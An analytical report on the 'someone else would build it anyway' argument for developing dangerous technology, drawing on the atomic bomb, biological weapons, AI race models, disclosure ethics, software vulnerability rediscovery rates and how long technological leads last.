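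The forecast that Germany might get the bomb first had brought people into the project, but by 1944 they had these other reasons to finish it, none of which depended on Germany. The Manhattan Project had the Alsos mission to gather evidence about the German program, but no plan to act on that evidence. A careful developer that joins a race because of a particular rival could decide in advance what evidence about that rival would make it stop, and who would check.

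The bomb also gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. Soviet scientists had begun modest work on atomic weapons during the war, with help from spies in the West. After Hiroshima, Stalin told them to provide the weapons "in the shortest possible time", according to the essay from the Federation of American Scientists. The physicist Peter Kapitsa later told an American colleague he had known his country would have to have the bomb because the United States had it. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually anyway, but the Americans had shown that it was possible and made it urgent.

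### Biological weapons: wrong in both directions

The Allies also greatly overestimated Germany's biological weapons programme, the one they feared most. Britain and the United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, partly because they feared that Germany was doing so. British scientists tested anthrax bombs on sheep on a Scottish island in 1942, and the Americans opened a research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland the following year. After the war, investigators found that Germany had done little offensive work and that Hitler had forbidden it. Japan did have a biological weapons programme and used it in China, so the Allies were right to think that such weapons were possible. The American programme continued for almost 25 years after Germany surrendered.

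President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work in "closed cities" that did not appear on most maps. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

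The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, publicly and without conditions, and the Soviet Union built more of them. This is the best historical evidence that restraint by one side may not restrain the other. Someone who predicted then that *p* would stay high would have been right.

This doesn't mean the United States should have kept its weapons. They would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, and the convention still allowed research for defence. The Americans' most serious problem was that they did not know how large the Soviet programme had become. Soviet scientists knew as little about what the Americans were doing. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme before emigrating to the United States, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and thought the Americans were hiding their work. The convention provided for no inspections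 that might have changed their minds. If Alibek's account is right, the Soviet scientists accepted the same argument as the physicists of 1939, that someone worse was building the weapon anyway.

### A model of a race

Competition can also change how safely each developer works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a number drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

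A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, then in equilibrium both choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If one team lowered its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 0.75 on average, because one win in four ends in disaster, so the team would gain about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the chance of disaster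 in each of those wins would rise by 0.01, for a loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

Now suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.0 and 0.8 and both teams know this. With *e* = 1, the weaker team regards defeat as no better than disaster, so it is willing to drop every precaution, which would give it a score of 0.8. The stronger team can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.2, the stronger team could have kept its safety level at 0.8.

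Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster, again with a maximum capability of 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

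The race usually becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, or when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But when there is less enmity between them, teams can be safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

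The teams in this model differ only in capability, and none is careful by nature, so the model can't be used to estimate how much good an unusually conscientious developer would do. But a conscientious developer who joins a race because it thinks its rival would be a terrible winner has, in the model's terms, very high enmity. The model predicts that the more firmly the developer believes this, the more safety it will give up to win.

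### Races between governments

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a version with two states. They call a race *decisive* if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. In a less decisive race, the weaker state may still win by chance, so each state gains less by cutting corners. They found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Unless the race is very decisive, knowing a rival's capability reduces the risk, because a state that learns it is far behind may try less hard.

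One of their examples is the race to build long-range missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the Americans hurried to catch up instead of giving up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four, when they had 40. By 1965 they had more than 1,000.

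*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also lets states wait until they understand the technology better before using it. A state that is behind will usually wait if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or too weak to win by using the technology early. But if it is very hostile and fairly capable, it may use a dangerous version early because it sees no other way to win. The shared risk then falls if the state behind catches up.

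In the 2013 model, by contrast, a leader whose lead everyone knows about becomes safer as the lead grows. A careful developer might conclude that it should get as far ahead as possible. In the later model, this could make a capable enemy desperate, though a lead large enough to make the enemy give up would be safer. A developer can't learn from either model which kind of rival it has. Both models also depend on their assumptions about what states want, and governments often don't know how far ahead they are, as Khrushchev's boast illustrates.

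### George and the laboratory job

Philosophers have disagreed about whether the fact that someone worse would do the work makes it right to do it oneself. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with young children who is struggling to find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

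A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would probably tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams argued that this overlooks people's special responsibility for what they do themselves. He also thought that George's opposition to these weapons helps shape his life, so telling him to set it aside because of what another man would do attacks his integrity.

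Critics reply that this kind of integrity can be self-indulgent. If more people die because George refuses, his clean conscience does not help them. This objection is serious when George can be confident about what the other man would do. Williams stipulated this in his story, but a real chemist would be relying on the word of a colleague who is trying to fill the job.

George also differs from a careful developer because he would do some good by working slowly. A developer that wants a head start has to work at least as fast as the enthusiast George would replace. It may use the results better, but it can't also claim to be slowing the research down.

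Jonathan Glover took up the general excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He was more willing than Williams to judge actions by their results, but he thought people often use the excuse too easily. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred hungry people, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits become uneasy about the harm they are doing, so on their next raid each takes just one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers lose as much food as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if nobody could notice that share by itself.

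The bean example applies best to a developer whose work is one small part of a dangerous field. It doesn't fully answer George's colleague, who claims that somebody else would do exactly the same harm if George refused. If that is certain, refusing does not reduce the harm. But Glover pointed out that a refusal can have side effects, such as influencing what other people do. Rotblat's departure had almost none at the time, because security officers at Los Alamos did not allow him to discuss his reasons. He and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Nobody can know how many colleagues would have followed him if he had been free to explain.

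### Is there a race with China?

In AI, American companies and politicians mention China more often than any other rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". He reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. There are also many smaller competitors. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

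These figures show that AI development would continue if one American company stopped. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if all the American companies stopped. A count of projects includes many that could never afford to train a leading model, and a country can be close behind partly because the leader has shown which methods work. We can't know whether Chinese developers would continue alone without knowing why they are building AI, and we can't infer their reasons from the size of the gap.

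Several scholars reject the idea of an arms race. In a 2023 article in Time, the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. She compared humanity to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting across because Bob might do it otherwise, and less carefully. Her comparison is persuasive if developers are likely to lose control of advanced AI. Someone who thinks that unlikely, and mainly fears what a rival government would do with the technology, will still think the race is worth winning.

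Mathematical models also disagree on this point. In a RAND model of the competition, incentives continue to favour faster development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to agree on a moratorium. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can outweigh the benefit of winning if the advantage of being first is not too large. A government that sees coming second as being conquered will find RAND's conclusion more plausible.

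*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a dispute about whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the long period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's case depends on the race being open, but the Soviet missile boast and the secret biological weapons programme suggest that governments in a race are usually reluctant to let rivals see their true capabilities.

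In another of the essays, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are mistaken. Talk of a race can therefore help start one. If American officials announce that they must dominate AI before China does, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up even if they had not planned to.

### How joining a race changes the odds

A developer can raise *p* by taking part. It shows investors that the technology is worth paying for, trains engineers who later leave for other companies, and publishes methods that rivals can copy. It also becomes one of the "others" that the next developer cites as a reason to build. Altman wanted to start OpenAI because Google might otherwise be first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start another laboratory. Both laboratories' founders could reasonably say that AI was coming anyway, but their own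 work helped make that true.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose two careful companies are building a dangerous technology, and a malicious actor has a 90% chance of getting it if both continue. If only one stopped, the chance would fall to 85%, because the other would still attract money and spread knowledge. If both stopped, it would fall to 30%. As in the earlier examples, suppose the malicious actor would cause a harm of 100 with the technology, and each company would cause a harm of 5 by building it.

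One company deciding alone compares 90% with 85%. By the break-even condition, building makes sense if defences would prevent more than about 11% of the harm. If the two companies decide together, they compare 90% with 30% and cause a harm of 10 between them, so the threshold rises to about 78%. If they expect defences to prevent half of the harm, each is right to continue as long as the other does, even though there would be less harm if both stopped.

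So the claim that someone else will build it can be true for each developer and still be a poor reason for all of them to go ahead. If one company stops alone, the chance only falls from 90% to 85%, but either company can offer to stop if the other does. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's position is that any slowdown should cover the whole industry, which fits this reasoning. A company that made the offer would lose little if its rivals refused, provided it could check whether those who accepted had stopped.

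## When knowledge helps defenders more than attackers

A careful developer that discovers something dangerous can tell everyone, only the people who could build a defence, or nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe drew up their list of factors for this decision after a dispute about AI in which both sides borrowed their reasoning from software security.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for warning a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often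 wait only about a month before going public. A team at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover and eventually released it to everyone, arguing that people have to study an attack to defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such arguments often made sense for software flaws but couldn't be assumed to hold for AI.

### What attackers gain

Publishing a discovery doesn't help attackers who would have learned of it anyway. They might make it themselves or hear of it from other attackers, so a single capable group can make secrecy pointless by sharing what it knows. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only about the most capable attackers. A hostile state may employ researchers who could repeat the work, but most criminals don't.

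Researchers often also argue that another team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this out of the calculation. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", which avoids the trap where two companies each carry on because the other does.

Attackers also have to understand the discovery and put it to use. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others would be useless without expensive equipment and years of further work. Information meant for defenders can also help attackers, since the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

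What the researchers release also affects who benefits. Working code mostly helps unskilled attackers, because skilled ones could write it themselves from a description. A new scientific idea mostly helps skilled attackers who could not quite have thought of it themselves. A trained AI model helps people who can't afford to train one. Researchers can therefore publish a warning without releasing the code.

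### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know about the danger. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, a warning adds little. A warning is much more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know where to look.

Once defenders know about a weakness, enough people have to work on a remedy, and an effective one has to be possible. Engineers can sometimes remove a weakness with a small change, but some weaknesses are basic to how the system works. Engineers may also be able to detect an attack but not stop it. Then the remedy has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can repair it once for every visitor, but a remedy that millions of people must each adopt takes longer and costs more.

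### A browser flaw and a virus

Two cases show how these factors combine. One is a flaw in a web browser that updates itself automatically. The other is a discovery about how a virus could escape existing vaccines, when a new vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. The numbers are invented, and the method of combining them is original to this report.

| Factor | Browser flaw | Virus discovery |
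|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers learn it without publication | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that attackers who know it can use it | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that defenders learn it without publication | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that enough people look for a remedy | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that an effective remedy is possible | 95% | 50% |
| Share of the harm that the remedy prevents, given how long it takes to spread | 90% | 30% |

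Multiplying the last three rows gives the share of harm that informed defenders can expect to prevent, which is 85.5% for the browser flaw and 12% for the virus. Suppose an undefended attack would cause 100 units of harm in either case.

If the researchers publish, attackers and defenders both know. The expected harm is then about 7 for the browser flaw (0.5 × (1 − 0.855) × 100) and about 9 for the virus (0.1 × (1 − 0.12) × 100).

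If the researchers tell nobody, attackers have to make the discovery themselves. For the browser, that gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, which falls to about 25 because defenders may find the flaw too. For the virus, it gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5, and the small chance that defenders also make the discovery barely changes the figure.

Publishing therefore cuts the expected harm from the browser flaw by more than two-thirds but multiplies the expected harm from the virus by about 18. Requiring researchers to publish everything after 90 days would reveal the virus discovery years before there was a vaccine, while forbidding publication would leave browser users exposed to a flaw that attackers will probably find.

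Separate rules for software and biology would not be enough either. Suppose the same flaw is in hospital pumps that technicians have to update by hand, so the remedy prevents only 10% of the harm instead of 90%. The expected harm is then about 45 if the flaw is published and 29 if it is kept secret. In the virus case, publishing would be slightly better than silence, even with such poor defences, if attackers had a 95% chance of making the discovery themselves.

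Researchers can also tell only the defenders. For the browser flaw, this is better than publishing because the company can send out a repair while many attackers still don't know about the flaw, and the expected harm falls to about 4. For the virus, privately warning vaccine developers reduces the expected harm from 0.49 to 0.44. But this defence is so weak that even a small loss of secrecy can outweigh its benefit. If a leak raised the attackers' chance of learning the discovery from 5% to 6%, the expected harm would be 0.53, which is worse than telling no one.

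### Open code and minefields

Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". Each group presumably understands its own work, so in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked why they disagree.

He concluded that programmers and armies face different kinds of attack. Programmers who publish their code reveal little to attackers, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret anyway. Outsiders who read the code may also help to repair it. An army that publishes a map of its minefields shows the enemy a safe route and is unlikely to receive many useful suggestions.

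Whether secrecy helps defenders depends a lot on how easily attackers can experiment. An attacker can copy a program and try to break into it thousands of times at home without the owner noticing. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* summarises Swire as arguing that secrecy helps little when probing is easy, but makes more sense when it is difficult, impossible or pointless. A soldier who probes a minefield, for example, may be killed before reporting what they found. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, also considers whether attackers can repeat an attack and share what they learn, which may expose a secret that survived the first attack.

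Swire also considered information that greatly helps both attackers and defenders, such as the details of a fraud that criminals are using against several banks. The banks need to warn each other, but a public warning might produce imitators, so they can share the details only among themselves. Similarly, the team that tested DNA screening gave its most sensitive data only to researchers whom experts had approved.

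### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research often had more in common with the harder cases than with ordinary software. They gave the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up and that no company can remove with a software update.

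Software that recognises artificial voices might help, but someone would have to run it on people's calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers. Attackers can also adapt. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were writing about fake text and voices. A model that finds flaws in software is different because engineers can at least patch those flaws.

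### Searching until the flaws run out

Even if both sides have such a model, one may gain an advantage. In the models from *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, and each side has the same chance, *f*, of finding any particular flaw. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. The expected number of those is 100 × *f* × (1 − *f*).

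| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

When both sides search very little, they rarely find the same flaw, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. As both sides search more, the number of flaws attackers can use grows until each side finds half of all the flaws. After that, more searching leaves attackers with fewer usable flaws because defenders repair so many.

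Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army can't guard a long border, so an invader can look for a gap. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

Some security engineers expect AI to bring software to a stage where knowledge of flaws helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement that LWN (2026) reproduced in April, they wrote that, as far as they had seen, Claude Mythos Preview could find every kind of flaw that human experts can find, and they called this "great news for defenders". Attackers lose an advantage when flaws that only people could find become easy to find. Until then, an attacker can spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders can't search the whole program that carefully.

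Knowledge of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers only if, among other conditions, the supply of flaws runs out. But programmers keep adding new ones as they change software. In *Taking Stock*, a study of how often separate people find the same flaw, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note that a company's repairs may only keep pace with the flaws it introduces. If so, attackers always have new ones to look for.

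Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, because attackers can still use any that remain. If defenders in the example found 99 flaws and repaired only half, attackers with equally good tools would have about 50 to choose from.

The two sides also have to search about equally hard. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders only 50%, attackers can use 45 flaws, more than anywhere in the table. This could easily happen to a small software project whose volunteers can't afford the best models.

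Defenders who search for flaws as hard as attackers do may still miss some if the two sides use different methods. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten AI models could find publicly recorded vulnerabilities that other AI systems had discovered. All ten missed the same 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them in programs written in C, an older language still used for operating systems. A defender who relied only on these models could scan repeatedly and still miss flaws that a more capable attacker could find.

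Some dangers have no fixed supply of flaws to find. A company can train an employee to recognise one fraudulent phone call, but the criminal can make up another story. Where no remedy is possible, as with some viruses, investing more in finding weaknesses only reveals more problems that nobody can fix.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In the table of two cases, the chance that attackers would learn the discovery anyway mattered most. For software, researchers have tried to measure something close to this chance, the *rediscovery rate*, which is how often someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already found.

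Two studies in 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often others find the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-days (flaws for which no fix yet exists). It estimated that others would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection in a year, CyberScoop reported. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of this happening in the first 90 days was below 1%, and the average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years.

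Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four widely used pieces of software. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android operating system | 352 | 21.9% |
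| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. These are the study's revised figures, because Herr and colleagues had at first wrongly counted some duplicate reports that Google's automatic testing system generated.

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different events. Ablon and Bogart started with secret flaws and checked whether they became public, while Herr and colleagues started with reported flaws and looked for a second report. People who search openly for rewards probably find many of the same easy flaws. The RAND collection was meant to resemble the arsenal of a sophisticated state, which would choose flaws for their usefulness in operations. About 60% of the flaws in the collection were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's,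 whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs.

Neither study measures how often malicious actors find the flaw, which is what a careful developer most needs to know. Lawfare points out that if another intelligence agency found one of the RAND flaws and kept quiet, RAND's study would not count that discovery. The blogger hboeck argues that nobody could calculate the 5.7% figure without knowing every zero-day that everyone had found.

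Herr and colleagues have a similar problem, because criminals don't report their discoveries, and other people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. Record-keeping is also poor. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The 3.5% figure for OpenSSL is therefore probably too low. Other errors inflate the rediscovery rate, since people occasionally report the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards. On balance, Herr and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated rediscovery.

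### What automated search changes

Both studies describe a time when finding serious flaws took scarce human expertise. By 2026 many people could run similar AI models on the same code. Willy Tarreau is a software developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux operating system. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said the Linux security list used to receive two or three reports a week but now received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Two people reporting the same bug had "never happened before", he said, but now it happened every day.

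Some of this increase would have happened even if the tools had nothing in common. When the number of reports rises more than tenfold, people will report the same bug more often because more of them are searching. But similar tools also seem to matter. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplicates on researchers running the same AI tools on the same code. They sent their findings to a private list, so they couldn't see what others had already reported.

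Other projects have had the same experience. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among open-source security developers, Lang (2026) wrote that Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups during embargoes, when everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret while someone prepares a fix. Bagnall (2026) replied that for Samba, a file-sharing program, "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs were reported more than once. This is an impression from one project, and it isn't far above some figures from before AI. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes, told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next most severe.

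Benchmarks provide more controlled but narrower evidence. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran several AI models on the same code five times each. Of the 158 model findings that matched flaws found by Snyk's own scanner, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Nearly half of the models' other findings appeared in only one run. Some of these other findings may have been false alarms, and others may have been real flaws that the scanner missed. The 85% figure therefore applies only to flaws that an existing tool could already detect, which are probably also the easiest for attackers to find.

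Scans find harder flaws less predictably. In *HoF-Bench*, scanning the code four times instead of once found roughly 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model, and splitting the same number of scans among different models found even more. An attacker or defender who pays for repeated scans can therefore find flaws that one scan would miss.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested publicly available models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Although the experimenters gave the models the right file, so they didn't have to search a whole program, GPT-5.5 found only two of the six flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, and the models might have found more with a larger search budget. But the test suggests that a flaw found with the most advanced model may stay hidden, at least for a while,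 from people who have only publicly available models.

The Linux developers have nevertheless changed their rules for bugs found with AI. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page tells anyone who finds one to "treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It also asks them not to publish a working demonstration. This warns maintainers without giving unskilled attackers the code.

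The browser example shows why a higher rediscovery rate would justify such a rule. When attackers had a 60% chance of finding the flaw anyway, telling the company privately reduced the expected harm to about 4, compared with 7 for publishing. At a 95% chance, the expected harm from private disclosure also rises to about 7, so secrecy has almost no benefit.

Bagnall still thought suppliers should release their patches together, even if the flaw was no longer much of a secret. AI models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack, so a fix from one supplier endangers everyone who uses the same code in another product. He also doubted that every project needed the same process. Some engineers at his company seemed to spend all their time planning upgrades to a single cloud system, yet their own workstations updated everyday programs automatically.

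## How long a head start lasts

When several people find the same Linux bug on the same day, none of them has a head start. A developer who builds a new technology can usually expect one, because rivals have to build it too, steal it, or wait for someone to give it away.

### Five ways to lose a lead

A rival may develop the same capability independently. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, that simulates an attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second within weeks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

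Rivals can also learn that something is possible, and so that money spent on it probably won't be wasted. Four months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai may already have planned this, but Anthropic had shown that a model could find them.

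Spies or criminals can steal a technology, and someone with legitimate access can leak it. With AI, a theft or leak may involve copying only one set of files.

AI developers can also lose a lead through *distillation*, where a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival needs only a customer account. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made this way without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) responds that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. But The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why another Chinese model, Kimi K3, is weak at the hardest kinds of hacking. This is plausible because a copy can learn only from the answers it gets, and American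 companies block most requests for attack code from ordinary customers.

These routes affect the break-even condition differently. A rival who makes the discovery independently would have made it even if the careful developer had abstained, so independent discovery raises both *p* and *q*. Theft, leaks, distillation and proof that the technology is possible can happen only after somebody has built it, so they mainly raise *q*. A short lead therefore supports going first only if rivals would have been close behind even without a leader to follow.

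### The Soviet bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American lead lasted a little over four years.

Espionage shortened the American lead on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and a younger colleague, Theodore Hall, separately passed on secrets. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The American government also gave away information in the Smyth Report, its official history of the project, published in August 1945. The report left out the bomb's design but revealed which methods of making the explosive material had worked.

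Even so, the historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. Spies could not supply enough uranium or build the reactors, and Soviet physicists had to check what they received in case it was wrong. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one they had copied. By Holloway's estimate, espionage took two or three years off an American lead that might have lasted six or seven.

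American officials expected their head start to last longer. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. General Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. A careful developer who plans its defences around a head start has to guess how long it will last, and the Americans guessed badly even though they knew better than anyone how hard the bomb was to build.

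A longer lead might not have provided much protection, because nobody had a good defence against an atomic bomb. The United States used part of its lead to propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, but it could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency once had a secret hacking tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool.

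Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017 for the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploits. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

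By then the patch had been available for 59 days. The health service's technology body had twice told hospitals to install it, and most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that it would have protected. The adaptation time for those hospitals was longer than two months, even though the patch was free and someone else had already made it.

The NSA's lead had lasted for years, but it did almost nothing for defenders because the agency was using the flaw to spy. The Shadow Brokers' leak also helped attackers more than the patch did, because it gave everyone a finished exploit. A skilled attacker could have found the flaw by studying the patch, but would still have had to write a reliable exploit.

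### Why capabilities get cheaper

Most technologies become cheaper over time, so they can spread even if nobody steals or leaks them. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how this works for AI in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls because better chips provide more computation per dollar and developers find training methods that need less of it.

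Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford to reach a given level of capability (the *access effect*), and every developer can get better results from its existing budget (the *performance effect*). The company that spends the most can therefore stay ahead even as its earlier achievements spread to others. Since that company will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability, Pilz, Heim and Brown want such companies to test for dangers and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare for the time when many people have that capability.

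Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it halves every nine months. After ten halvings, or seven and a half years, someone could match it for about $100,000. Toner calls the time before a leader's capability becomes widely available the adaptation buffer. In this example, the buffer would last for years if criminals had to train their own models.

The head start is much shorter in practice because criminals can wait for a rich company to train a similar model and publish the parameters. It therefore ends when the least cautious company that can build such a model releases one. Z.ai, for instance, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by only two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

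### The gap between open and closed models

Researchers can estimate the buffer by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. In July 2026 UK AISI published its first such comparison for cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suited to a beginner with some technical background and others hard enough to need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November, a gap of almost seven months. UK AISI has more confidence in the results from the short tasks because there were many more of them.

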